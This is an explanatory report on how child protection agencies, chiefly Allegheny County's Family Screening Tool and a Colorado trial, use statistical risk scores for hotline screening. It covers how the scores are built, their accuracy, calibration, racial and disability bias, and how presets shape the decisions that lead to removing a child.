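# Child protection hotline risk scores and the decision to remove a child

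## From a hotline call to foster care: the steps and who decides

Child protection agencies in the United States receive allegations of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them and, in a small share of cases, remove a child from the parents' care. Some agencies now give their hotline staff a statistical risk score to help them choose which allegations to investigate. The best-known tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the county around Pittsburgh, has used since August 2016. It produces a score from 1 to 20 that ranks a child by the predicted chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years. County officials say that nobody who decides on removal sees the score. Hotline staff decide only whether to send someone to the house, so the score's effect on any later removal depends on the people and rules in between.

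### The report and the screening decision

A case begins with a report, which is a call or message to a hotline alleging that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. (Federal statisticians call this a "referral" and use "report" only once an agency has accepted it.) Teachers, doctors, police officers and other mandated reporters are required by law to report their suspicions. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together*) ran a randomized trial of a score much like Allegheny's, mandated reporters make three-quarters of the reports.

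A hotline worker, called the screener, records the caller's account. The agency then either screens the report in, which sends it to an investigator, or screens it out, which closes it without an investigation. Staff commonly screen out a report because it alleges nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, contains too little information to act on, or should go to another agency. In Allegheny, the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor may make the decision. In the Colorado county, a team of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, meets on the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's past reports and any contact with the criminal courts, another takes notes, and the team talks until it agrees. In both places, the decision takes minutes and is based on one caller's account and whatever is in the files, because nobody has yet gone to see the child.

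Agencies screen in a little under half of all reports. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the latest annual federal report, gives the federal figure as 47.1 percent of an estimated 4,365,000 reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. The previous federal edition, the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, gives 47.5 percent, based on the 46 states that count both screened-in and screened-out reports. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, uses the same 2024 count of 2,058,720 screened-in reports but a smaller total of 4,087,496, which makes the share about 50 percent. The totals probably differ because the Children's Bureau estimates the missing numbers for states that do not count the reports they screen out.

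A mistaken decision to screen out a report is easy to reverse if someone makes a new one, which starts the process again, but the child waits in the meantime. The family often never learns that anyone called. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated.

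### Pennsylvania's two types of report

Pennsylvania law sorts reports into two types, and only one of them leaves the screener a choice. An abuse report alleges something that meets the state's legal definition of child abuse, such as physical or sexual abuse. A general report alleges a risk of harm that falls short of that definition. Annie E. Casey Foundation's *General Protective Services* lists homelessness, domestic violence, a caregiver's drug use, inadequate supervision and a family's inability to provide basic necessities among the usual concerns. (The state's own abbreviations are CPS for abuse reports and GPS for general ones, which invites confusion, because "CPS" elsewhere means the whole agency.)

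The county must investigate every abuse report, whatever the score, but it may screen out a general report without investigating. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) uses abuse reports as a comparison group because the AFST could not change whether anyone investigated them. The score can still affect decisions on most reports, since general reports made up about 82 percent of the county's total after the AFST was introduced. Child Welfare Monitor counted 176,496 general reports and 41,070 abuse reports statewide in 2024.

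Most neglect allegations are classed as general reports, and neglect was a factor in 63 percent of entries into foster care nationwide in fiscal 2024, according to Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026). So general reports, where the score can make a difference, include the kind of allegation behind most removals.

The national screening rate can't be used to estimate Allegheny's, because Pennsylvania does not send its general reports to the federal database. The omission also distorts the state's profile. In CWLA's *Pennsylvania's Children* (2026), neglect accounts for 14.2 percent of the state's confirmed victims, compared with 65.4 percent nationally. Allegheny County's evaluators found that the probability of investigating a general report rose by 2 percentage points after the county adopted the AFST, a relative increase of 3.8 percent.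 These figures imply that roughly half of general reports were investigated before the change, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise.

### The investigation and the safety decision

Once the agency screens a report in, an investigator visits the home and speaks to the child, the parents and often the person who called. This gives the agency its first evidence beyond the call and existing records. Some states send some families to a gentler track, called "alternative response", in which a worker offers services to parents who agree to take part. That track produces no finding of abuse, and the agency can't remove a child unless it moves the case back to an investigation.

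An investigator has to judge whether maltreatment happened and whether the child is safe at home now, and the two judgments have different deadlines. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Child Protective Services 2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives the state's deadlines for abuse reports. The county must see the child immediately if the child needs emergency custody or if the report leaves that unclear. Otherwise it has 24 hours, provided it has already ensured the child's immediate safety, for example by keeping the alleged abuser away. The finding is due within 30 days, or 60 if the investigator documents a good reason, such as pending medical results. In 2022 most investigations took more than 30 days. If the agency finds abuse based on the evidence rather than a court ruling, its administrator must approve the finding and its lawyer reviews it.

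Few investigations end in a finding of abuse or neglect. Pennsylvania's agencies substantiated 11.6 percent of 39,486 abuse reports in 2025, according to the state's Department of Human Services. Nationally, 15.8 percent of the children who received an investigation or alternative response in 2024 were classified as victims.

The safety decision leads to removal, and it can come weeks before the agency determines whether the allegation was true. The investigator, usually with a supervisor, can decide on the first visit that a child cannot stay. Much more often, the agency confirms maltreatment and leaves the child at home. There were 532,228 confirmed victims in fiscal 2024 and 167,730 entries into foster care, so even if every child who entered care had been a confirmed victim, more than two-thirds of victims would have stayed out of it. Many families get services instead. In Allegheny County,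 the share of investigated children for whom the county opened a service case fell by 8 percentage points, or 20 percent, after the AFST was introduced, which implies a change from about 40 percent to about 32 percent. The county attributes the drop mainly to other policy changes, since abuse cases showed a similar drop.

When an investigation finds nothing, it ends but leaves a record. Pennsylvania keeps an unfounded abuse report on its statewide register for a year and must then erase it within 120 days. The county agency may keep its own copy indefinitely to help with future risk assessments. The Colorado tool draws most of its predictive power from a household's past involvement with the agency, so a visit made in error could plausibly raise the family's score the next time somebody calls.

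### Removal and the courts

An agency that wants to remove a child normally petitions a judge for an order first. The judge reads or hears the agency's evidence, and the child stays at home unless the judge signs the order. If the danger seems too immediate to wait for a judge, a caseworker, a police officer or, in some states, a doctor can take the child at once. State law determines who may carry out these emergency removals and on what grounds.

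After an emergency removal, a judge holds a hearing, often within about 72 hours, to decide whether the child stays out of the home while the case continues. The judge has little to go on at that point beyond the agency's account and the parents' reply. At a fuller hearing, usually weeks later, the agency must prove its allegations. If it does, the judge decides where the child will live and what the parents must do to get the child back, such as getting addiction treatment or finding safer housing.

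Federal law sets deadlines once a child is in foster care. A court or an administrative panel must review the case at least every six months, and a hearing on the child's permanent future must take place within 12 months of entry into care. With some exceptions, the state must ask a court to end the parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the most recent 22 months in care. Only a judge can end those rights, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) the state has had to support its case with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

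Until then, a judge can still send the child home, which is the most common way children leave foster care. Of the children who left in fiscal 2024, 47 percent returned to their families, 28 percent went to adoptive parents and 18 percent went to legal guardians. Most of the rest reached adulthood in care. A parent can appeal the loss of parental rights, and some states allow a court to restore those rights in narrow circumstances, but the loss is in practice final once another family has adopted the child.

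A removal can also become harder to reverse for reasons largely unrelated to the original decision. Child Trends notes that recovery from addiction often takes longer than the federal timetable allows, and that many places lack adequate treatment for parents. A parent who is recovering may therefore still miss the court's deadline.

### How many children get that far

Figures from the Colorado county give a rough estimate of how often investigation and removal follow a report. Its teams screened in about 30 percent of reports. Over the 17 months of the trial, the agency removed 2 percent of the 4,681 children in it, and callers reported each child 2.2 times on average. That is about 9 removals for every 1,000 times a report named a child. If about 300 of those 1,000 led to an investigation, removal followed roughly 3 percent of the investigations.

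That is an approximation. It combines a share of reports (30 percent) with a share of children (2 percent), and the average report names 2.24 children. It also assumes that every removal resulted from a report the agency had screened in. Counting each child once, however many times people called, gives about 20 removals per 1,000 children.

The national ratio is somewhat higher. In 2024, agencies investigated or offered an alternative response for 40.6 of every 1,000 American children, or about 3 million. The 167,730 entries into foster care therefore equal between 5 and 6 for every 100 of these children. This ratio overstates how often hotline reports lead to foster care, because some children enter care for other reasons, such as their own behavior.

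### Distance, and checks before and after the act

The distance between a risk score and a removal can mean the number of human decisions between them, or how much the score changes a child's chance of removal. Many decisions offer little protection if each person simply passes the case along, and a score that staff read moments before a removal would make no difference if they ignored it.

The Colorado figures give a first estimate of the second measure. If a score changes the decision on a report from "screen out" to "screen in", the chance that the report ends in removal rises from almost nothing to perhaps 3 in 100. But that is an average over all investigations. Scores change decisions on reports that staff might have decided either way, and the chance of removal for those children could be lower or higher.

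The timing of each human decision also matters. Prior approval can prevent an act, because no one may act without it. Retrospective review takes place after the act, when a reviewer can only stop it from continuing and sometimes order a remedy.

In an invented case, a school nurse in Allegheny County reports on Monday that a six-year-old girl keeps arriving hungry and that her mother seemed drunk at the school gate. Nobody alleges an injury, so this is a general report. The AFST gives the girl a score of 16, the screener recommends an investigation, and the supervisor agrees. The supervisor's decision is prior approval, because a caseworker could not have visited the home without it. On Tuesday evening a caseworker finds the girl and her baby brother alone and cannot reach any adult. With more time, she would have asked a judge for an order, which would also have been prior approval. Instead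 she calls the police, and an officer takes both children into custody. On Friday morning a judge hears the case and can send the children home that afternoon. This is retrospective review, because the children have already spent three nights away.

In this case, the supervisor, the caseworker and the officer each made a decision between the score and the removal. The judge decided only after the removal. The other measure depends on whether the supervisor would have sent a caseworker based on the nurse's account alone, which the case file may not record. If the supervisor would have, the score of 16 made no difference.

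## What the score predicts and how it is calculated

The developers built the formula behind the AFST score using old reports. They noted what the county's files held on each family at the time and checked which children later entered foster care. A score's meaning therefore depends on which records they used, which outcome they checked and how old the reports were.

### From old reports to a score

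In Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), the developers describe the first version step by step. The team, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, used reports that the county received between April 2010 and April 2014. They made one row of data for each child in each report, so a call about two siblings produced two rows. The total came to 76,964 rows. (The county now speaks of nearly 77,000 referrals, but the number of calls must have been smaller.)

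For every row, the team built more than 800 candidate features from records the county already had on the date of the report. The features covered earlier reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, mental health and addiction treatment, and ZIP code poverty for the child, the parents, the alleged abuser and other people named in the report. Many features counted events over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, so a jail booking last month could carry a different weight from one last year.

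To shorten the list for the first version, the team used probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, and kept the features whose link with the outcome passed a statistical cutoff in repeated random samples. They called their cutoffs "rather arbitrary". The resulting formula for removal had 71 features.

Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe the second version, for which they switched to the LASSO, a form of logistic regression that discards weak features automatically. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

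p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

Here p is the predicted probability of removal, the x's are the child's 451 candidate features, the b's are their weights, and b₀ is a constant. In an invented example, a child whose sum z is −2.5 has a predicted probability of 7.6 percent. If a parent's jail record adds 0.7 to the sum, the probability rises to 14.2 percent.

A computer that is free to set 451 weights will fit some of them to accidents in the data. The LASSO discourages this by putting a price on every weight. The computer looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

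−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|)

For each row, y is 1 if the child was removed and 0 if not. The sum over all rows shrinks as the predicted probabilities get closer to what happened. The term after the plus sign is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how fast it grows. If giving a feature any weight would reduce the sum by less than it would increase the penalty, the best weight for that feature is exactly zero, and the feature drops out. In the second version, 126 of the 451 features remained. The developers chose λ by fitting the model on nine-tenths of the training data, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth had been used for testing.

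In the last step, the developers sorted the children in their data by predicted probability and cut the list into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted probability falls in the top 5 percent of that 2010–2014 comparison group. The six-year-old in the invented case above, who scored 16, ranks above three-quarters of that group.

Screeners see only the highest score of any child in the report, or a label based partly on it. If the girl's baby brother had scored 18, his score would have determined what the screener saw. Using the highest score raises the scores that screeners see. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of individual children, but Vaithianathan and colleagues found that 24 percent of reports met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, which required a score in that range and a child aged 16 or younger.

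### What changed between versions

The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, contained two formulas. One predicted removal within two years for children whose reports the county investigated. The other predicted a repeat report within two years for children whose reports it screened out. Screeners saw only the higher score, so a child who scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat report appeared as a 15.

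The developers dropped the prediction of repeat reports from the second version for several reasons. Parents fighting over custody may call the hotline repeatedly about the same complaint, which gives a child a high score even without serious maltreatment. Reporting is also the step at which Black children are most overrepresented, so a formula that predicts further reports reproduces that imbalance. Screeners often thought that cases with high repeat-report scores were not worth investigating. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-report score added no information beyond the removal score.

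| | AFST, first version | AFST, second version | Colorado county's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Removal, and repeat reports | Removal | Removal |
| Reports used to build it | April 2010 to April 2014 | April 2010 to July 2014 | 2010 to 2014 |
| Method | Probit regression | LASSO | LASSO |
| Uses the current allegation | No | Yes | No |

The Colorado tool does not use what the caller alleges, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. Grimon and Mills explain that a child with no history may therefore get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate, while a child with a long history may get a high score when the caller describes nothing that counts as maltreatment. The team reading the allegation has to correct for both.

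The first AFST also left out the allegation. Its developers wanted a measure of long-term risk to use alongside the screener's judgment of the immediate crisis. They added the allegation to the second version, partly because screeners relied on it heavily and might distrust a score that left it out. A supervisor who treats the allegation and an AFST score as two independent warnings may therefore count some of the same information twice.

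The second version also added birth records and dropped welfare records and most details of mental health treatment. The developers removed the welfare and mental health data for practical reasons rather than on principle, because the county's data systems had changed and the old categories no longer matched the new ones.

A third version was running in 2023, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also refers to Version 3 scores in an April 2024 paper, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. The county's current web page gives no version number. The evidence best supports Version 3 as the current version, but the county may have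 updated or replaced it since.

The April 2024 paper gives training dates only for the first version's data, so anyone reviewing the tool should ask when the current version's data end. All the reports used to build the first two versions predate a major change in Pennsylvania law in late 2014, which altered the definition of abuse and required more people to report it. The developers found that their repeat-report formula worked less well on the 2014 reports, whose two-year outcomes came after the change, but they saw no such decline in the removal formula. That is reassuring about the first year or two after the change, but it can't show whether a formula built on families from 2010 to 2014 still fits families reported in 2026.

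### How well the score ranks children

Developers usually summarize the accuracy of such a model with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen child who was not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The Colorado tool has an AUC of 0.76, which means that when one child has the outcome it predicts and another does not, it scores them in the wrong order about 24 times in 100. Grimon and Mills compare this with 0.72 in Allegheny, a figure from an internal county document of 2019. In the same year, Vaithianathan and colleagues published 0.76 for the second version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The developers originally reported about 0.76 for the first version too, but they had split some siblings between the data used to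 build the model and the data used to test it, which made the test too easy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives a corrected figure of 0.70.

An AUC depends only on the order in which the score ranks children. If every predicted probability were twice as high as it should be, the AUC would be the same. To find out what a score means for one child, a supervisor needs a calibration table, which shows the share of children with each score who were removed.

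Grimon and Mills give three of the probabilities that the Colorado tool displayed. A child's chance of removal within two years was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15, and 48 percent at 20, the highest possible score. So even at the highest score, slightly more than half of children are not removed within two years. At 15, which looks like three-quarters of the way up the scale, about 86 percent are not removed. The tool showed the probability in a corner of the screen, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

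Allegheny's figures are similar for the highest-scoring children. The county says that about half of those whose reports it investigated entered foster care within two years. In the first version's test data, 36 percent of the children in the top 7 percent of predicted risk were removed, compared with 2 percent of those in the lowest quarter.

Some of the 52 children who stay at home may have suffered harm that nobody acted on, and an investigation or a service may have made removal unnecessary for others, so they are not all false alarms. A removal also doesn't prove that the child was in danger, since agencies and judges sometimes remove children who would have been safe at home.

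The Colorado probabilities may also be too high for recent years. If 5 percent of the children in the trial scored 20, and 48 percent of them were removed, that group alone would account for 2.4 removals per 100 children in the trial. The agency removed only 2 per 100 across all scores. The comparison is rough, because the trial lasted 17 months and followed most children for less than two years, and the share who scored 20 may not have been 5 percent. Still, the discrepancy is a good reason to ask for a calibration table based on recent cases rather than on the data that produced the formula.

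### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The score predicts whether an agency and a court will remove a child from home, but a screener wants to know whether the child is in danger.

County officials have described the score both as a prediction of removal and as a prediction of harm. In April 2024 they wrote that the AFST estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 wording is much closer to what the published versions were built to predict. A supervisor who reads the web page could take a score of 20 to mean that about half of such children will suffer harm, but the data show only that about half of those investigated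 were removed. The two outcomes differ for many children, since most confirmed victims of maltreatment do not enter foster care.

The developers chose removal as the outcome to predict because the alternatives were worse. A confirmed finding of maltreatment would be a more direct measure of harm, but they considered such findings of little use for general reports, which make up most of the county's caseload. Deaths and near-deaths are clear-cut but too rare to predict. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the county received reports about only 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days later. The developers could calculate a score for 18 of those reports, and half scored 15 or higher. Removal is common enough to predict, and it at least shows that somebody had serious concerns.

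The county has also argued that removal is "reasonably independent" of its agency, because a judge decides and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. This is only partly convincing, because although a judge can refuse a removal the agency wants, judges rule on the cases the agency brings them. If no caseworker notices that a child is in danger, the child will usually count as "not removed" without a judge having considered the case.

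A better defense of the scores is that they also track injuries recorded by people outside the child protection system. For the first version, the developers matched children in the county's reports with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Among children whose highest score was 20, 3.14 percent had been treated for a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For self-inflicted injuries, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. For accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment, they were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. Some of these hospital visits came before the report, so an injury may have prompted the call or added to the family's record.

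The developers tested the second version by comparing children's hospital visits after a report. The odds of a later visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk reports as for other children. For injuries that suggested abuse, they were 1.46 times as high. As a check, the developers also compared visits for cancer, which maltreatment shouldn't cause. Those odds were 1.23 times as high, but the margin of error included the possibility of no difference. The developers concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

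Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. Among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, a statistically significant difference. The figure for suspected abuse in the same children was slightly lower, at 1.60. Part of the link between scores and injuries may therefore come from differences in health, or in which families use that hospital.

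The Colorado evidence is somewhat stronger, because Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. Children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment, and the pattern held across the main racial, ethnic and income groups. The hospital studies show that the score carries some information about harm, but not that a child with a 48 percent chance of removal has a 48 percent chance of being harmed.

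### Past decisions in the data

A model that predicts removal reproduces whatever led agencies to remove children in the past. If caseworkers in 2012 were more likely to remove children from families with a jail record than from other families at the same level of danger, the formula gives a jail record more weight than the danger justifies. The removal data can't distinguish this bias from a real difference in danger.

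The county also never observed what would have happened to each family under the other decision. The developers of the AFST explained in 2017 that to measure the danger to a child if nobody steps in, they would have needed data on children whom the county left alone. But the county had investigated about half of the reports, and the investigations changed what happened next. Suppose a caseworker visits a mother who is drinking heavily and finds her a treatment place, and the child stays safely at home. The county records "no removal", so families like hers look low-risk, even though the visit may have kept the child safe.

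The developers built the second version's formula from the 45,801 rows, out of 82,211, in which the county had investigated. The score therefore estimates how likely removal is if the county investigates the family, which is narrower than a screener might suppose. For the kinds of families that screeners used to screen out, the formula relies on investigated families with similar records. If screeners had good reasons for treating the two groups differently, such as something the caller said, the estimate may be wrong. In the first version's data, 13 percent of the children whose reports the county investigated were removed within two years, compared with 5 percent of those whose reports it screened out.

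Critics also worry that the scores can reinforce themselves. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to removal, and the removal then becomes evidence that similar families are dangerous. The score influences which homes investigators visit even if, as the county says, they never see it.

The AFST could not have influenced the removals that its second version was built to predict, because the outcome data end on July 31, 2016, and the county introduced the tool that August. But the formula also uses families' records, and investigations that followed from high scores have been adding to those records since 2016. Any version trained on removals after August 2016 would also be built to predict outcomes that the tool had influenced.

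### Design choices and disability

The ACLU audit examined how much the developers' technical decisions affected families. The county gave the auditors the weights of several versions and data very close to what the developers had used for the second version. Most of the findings apply to the version in use in July 2021, a slight update of the second. The auditors asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none.

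The tool shows only the highest score in a household. With that practice and the high-risk rule then in use, 33 percent of households with a Black member would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size did not explain the gap. Published accuracy tests, however, mostly treat each child separately. When the ACLU auditors tested the tool with one score or label per household, which is closer to its actual use, they sometimes found lower accuracy and larger racial gaps.

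The auditors also objected to features that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. A booking counts whatever the charge, even if the person was not convicted. When the auditors rebuilt the model without these features, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing juvenile probation records had the same effect.

Three features in the 2021 version drew on the county's records of mental health and addiction treatment, so they could reflect a disability. They recorded whether the child or the alleged abuser had ever used these services, and how recently a parent had. The auditors found that, among people whose records were otherwise identical, scores were 0 to 3 points higher when the alleged abuser had a treatment history. Three points can raise a family from 15 to 18, the threshold for the high-risk protocol. The records come from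 public agencies, so a parent who pays a private therapist probably doesn't appear in them. The third version brought back specific diagnoses, including conditions that count as disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Leaving out the treatment records also changed the AUC by less than 0.01. County officials have said that every factor in the model has significant predictive power. Both statements can be true, because when features carry similar information, each may help on its own while the model does nearly as well without it. For the same reason, deleting a feature may not remove the disadvantage it caused. But the audit weakens the claim that accuracy requires these records. The developers had already accepted a slightly lower AUC in exchange for a simpler model when they chose λ. Accepting another small loss to keep treatment history out of the score would have been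 a similar choice, and elected officials could reasonably have expected to make it.

The disability features also attracted federal attention. Early in 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) lists another Associated Press article, from March 2023, on how the tool may flag disabled parents. It is unclear whether the inquiry is still open, and a reported inquiry does not establish that the county broke the law.

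### The same problems elsewhere

A high AUC can be misleading, as a national system in Latin America shows. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe their organization's 2019–2020 audit of a model that scores 3.9 million children every month and sends local childhood offices a list of those at highest risk. Officials described the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted entry into a protection program that separates the child from the family. The auditors found that the developers had chosen this outcome from five candidates because it was the easiest to predict.

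The model's AUC was 0.94, far above Allegheny's. But only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, and a model can get a high AUC by correctly ranking the many children who were never at risk. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 73 percent of the separated children.

The model also produced many false alarms. If the threshold flagged the top 5 percent, the model would flag 5,000 out of 100,000 children. About 300 of the 100,000 would be separated from their families, and the model would flag 219 of them and miss 81. The other 4,781 flagged children would stay with their families, so fewer than 1 in 20 alerts would be followed by a separation.

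Allegheny scores only children whom somebody has already reported, so removal is much more common among them and the AUC is less inflated. The two systems still share a weakness in their choice of target. The Latin American audit recommended telling every user plainly what the model predicts, which Allegheny's current web page does not do. Outsiders cannot check the audit because the commissioning institutions never released it and Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country.

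Analysts now also use language models to write prediction code, which could make the same choices even harder to see. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk models. One was for a child protection hotline, using artificial records based on Allegheny's, and was meant to predict the risk of a repeat report if the agency screened the child out. A sound approach has to account for the past reports that led to investigations, for example by using only the children whose reports the agency had screened out.

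Without a hint in the prompt, none of the usable answers from the six older models did this for child welfare. The five newer models, which the researchers tested in September 2026, did it in 23 percent of answers. In another 57 percent, their written explanations mentioned the problem but their code did not address it. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how screening affects later reports and how the agency would use the predictions, the newer models' success rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Zhang and Coston chose the outcome for the models in advance, so they did not test whether a language model would question removal, or repeat reports, as a measure of harm.

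## How screeners turn a score into a decision

After running the AFST, a screener in Allegheny County sees either a number from 1 to 20 or a notice that the report falls under the "high-risk protocol" or the "low-risk protocol". Each protocol presets the decision, but a number does not. A family that scores 17 and a family that scores 18 may have similar predicted risks, but the county's rules treat their reports differently.

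### Allegheny's presets

By the time a screener runs the score, she has taken down the allegation, checked the names against county records and added anyone else in the household. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described what happens next:

- If the highest score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is younger than 16, the screener sees the high-risk notice instead of the number, and the software selects "investigate".
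- If the highest score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, she sees the low-risk notice instead of the number, and the software selects "do not investigate".
- In all other cases she sees the number, and the software selects nothing.

Supervisors can change either preset, and the county says they regularly do. The rules make it easier to add an investigation than to drop one. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that a supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk report, whereas staff can investigate a low-risk one without such approval.

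The county has changed the presets over time. Under the first version of the AFST, the software marked a report "mandatory screen-in" when any child's removal score was 18 or higher, although a supervisor could close it. The county added a low-risk protocol in November 2018. It initially applied to about 4 percent of reports, those with low scores and no child younger than 12, and the county extended it to the current limits in October 2019.

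There is no sign of a further change since April 2024. Rittenhouse and colleagues revised their paper in May 2026 and still give 12 and 18 as the latest cutoffs. The county's current web page gives no cutoffs. Their paper gives the age limit for the high-risk protocol as "16 or under" in one place and "under 16" in another, which matters only when the youngest child in the home is 16.

### How two Colorado counties use a score

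*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams in Douglas County, Colorado, used a similar score during a randomized trial. A team looked up the family's history, read the report, talked it over and reached a tentative decision before opening the score. It was then supposed to consider the score before making the decision final. The training materials told staff that no score required any particular action.

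Teams had the same discretion in the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, which Allegheny officials identify as Larimer County. They did not even have to open the tool, but they opened it for at least 73 percent of decisions.

Colorado teams also have a little more time than a lone screener. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about 3 on the family's history, 4.5 on the report itself and 3 on discussion. In the Colorado county that *Sibyl* (2021) describes, staff spent 5 to 10 minutes on a report and discussed it for only 1 or 2. If a report seemed urgent, a supervisor there could send an investigator without waiting for the next day's team meeting.

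### Three reports under both systems

Three invented reports show what difference the rules make. For simplicity, each family gets the same score in both places, although the actual formulas differ.

In the first report, about a family that scores 19, an aunt says her sister is using drugs again while caring for a four-year-old. The agency removed an older child years ago, and it investigated the same complaint this spring and found nothing.

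In the second, a neighbor says that a 13-year-old boy's stepfather often locks him out of the house at night. The boy is the only child. The family moved to the area last year, so the files contain almost nothing about them, and he scores 3.

The third is the school nurse's report from the earlier example, about the hungry six-year-old with a baby brother. The household's highest score is 16.

| Report | Allegheny | Colorado |
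|---|---|---|
| Possible drug use, score 19 | High-risk notice; "investigate" already selected; closing the report takes a supervisor's approval | Team leans toward closing because the complaint is old, sees 19, and may still close |
| Boy locked out, score 3 | Low-risk notice; "do not investigate" already selected; staff can investigate without special approval | Team leans toward a visit, sees 3, and may still send someone |
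| Hungry girl, score 16 | Number shown; nothing selected | Team reaches a view, sees 16, and may reconsider |

The Allegheny and Colorado systems could easily produce different results from the aunt's report. If nobody in Allegheny acts, an investigator will visit the mother for the second time this year, whereas in Colorado nobody will visit unless the team changes its decision because of the score of 19.

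The boy's report is a harder test of Allegheny's rules. His score is low partly because the county has little information about his family, but the screener sees the same notice as for a family with years of reassuring records. A screener who accepts the preset closes the report, and nobody checks on the boy unless someone calls again. The case for investigating comes almost entirely from what the neighbor said, so the screener's judgment matters most here.

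The girl's report would have no preset even if her household had scored 9, because both children are younger than 7. That age limit protects young children from a preset that favors closing the report.

### The choices behind each design

Agencies that buy or build a score have to decide whether staff will see a number, a label or both. Staff who see only a number can distinguish a 13 from a 17, but they get no recommended action. Members of the Douglas County teams complained about middling scores, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". A label recommends an action, but a supervisor considering an override can't tell from it whether the family scored 18 or 20. That difference can matter because predicted risk can rise steeply near the top of the scale. Showing the predicted probability with the label would give her both the recommendation and the detail. Allegheny County said in 2024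 that it might show several scores for different outcomes.

The strongest evidence for a preset is that it changes decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the AFST raised investigation rates mainly for the highest-scoring reports, and they attribute much of the tool's effect to the high-risk protocol. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) also reports substantial increases in investigations of children under that protocol after the tool's second version was introduced. Two of the three researchers on the Rittenhouse paper built the AFST and still work for the county on other projects, which they disclose.

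Grimon and Mills argue against making investigation compulsory above some score. They estimated the effects of such a rule in their Colorado county and concluded that teams free to use or ignore the score would probably have done better. Their argument is weaker against Allegheny's preset, which a supervisor can change, and their estimates come from simulations rather than from a county that tried the rule.

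A preset decision to investigate high-scoring families also affects families it doesn't cover. The share of reports that Allegheny County investigated stayed at about 45 percent when it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), probably because the agency was already investigating as many as its staff could handle. If so, each extra investigation of a high-scoring family means one fewer investigation of another family.

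Timing involves a different tradeoff. Someone who sees a score of 19 before the allegation may read an ambiguous allegation as more alarming than it is. Requiring a tentative decision before the score appears, as Douglas County did, prevents that, but people who have just agreed on a decision may defend it instead of reconsidering. Seeing the score earlier can also lead people to useful questions. Grimon and Mills analyzed teams' meeting notes and found that access to the score changed what the teams discussed. Teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. Allegheny falls between these approaches, because the screener knows the allegation before she runs the score but does not have to commit to a decision first.

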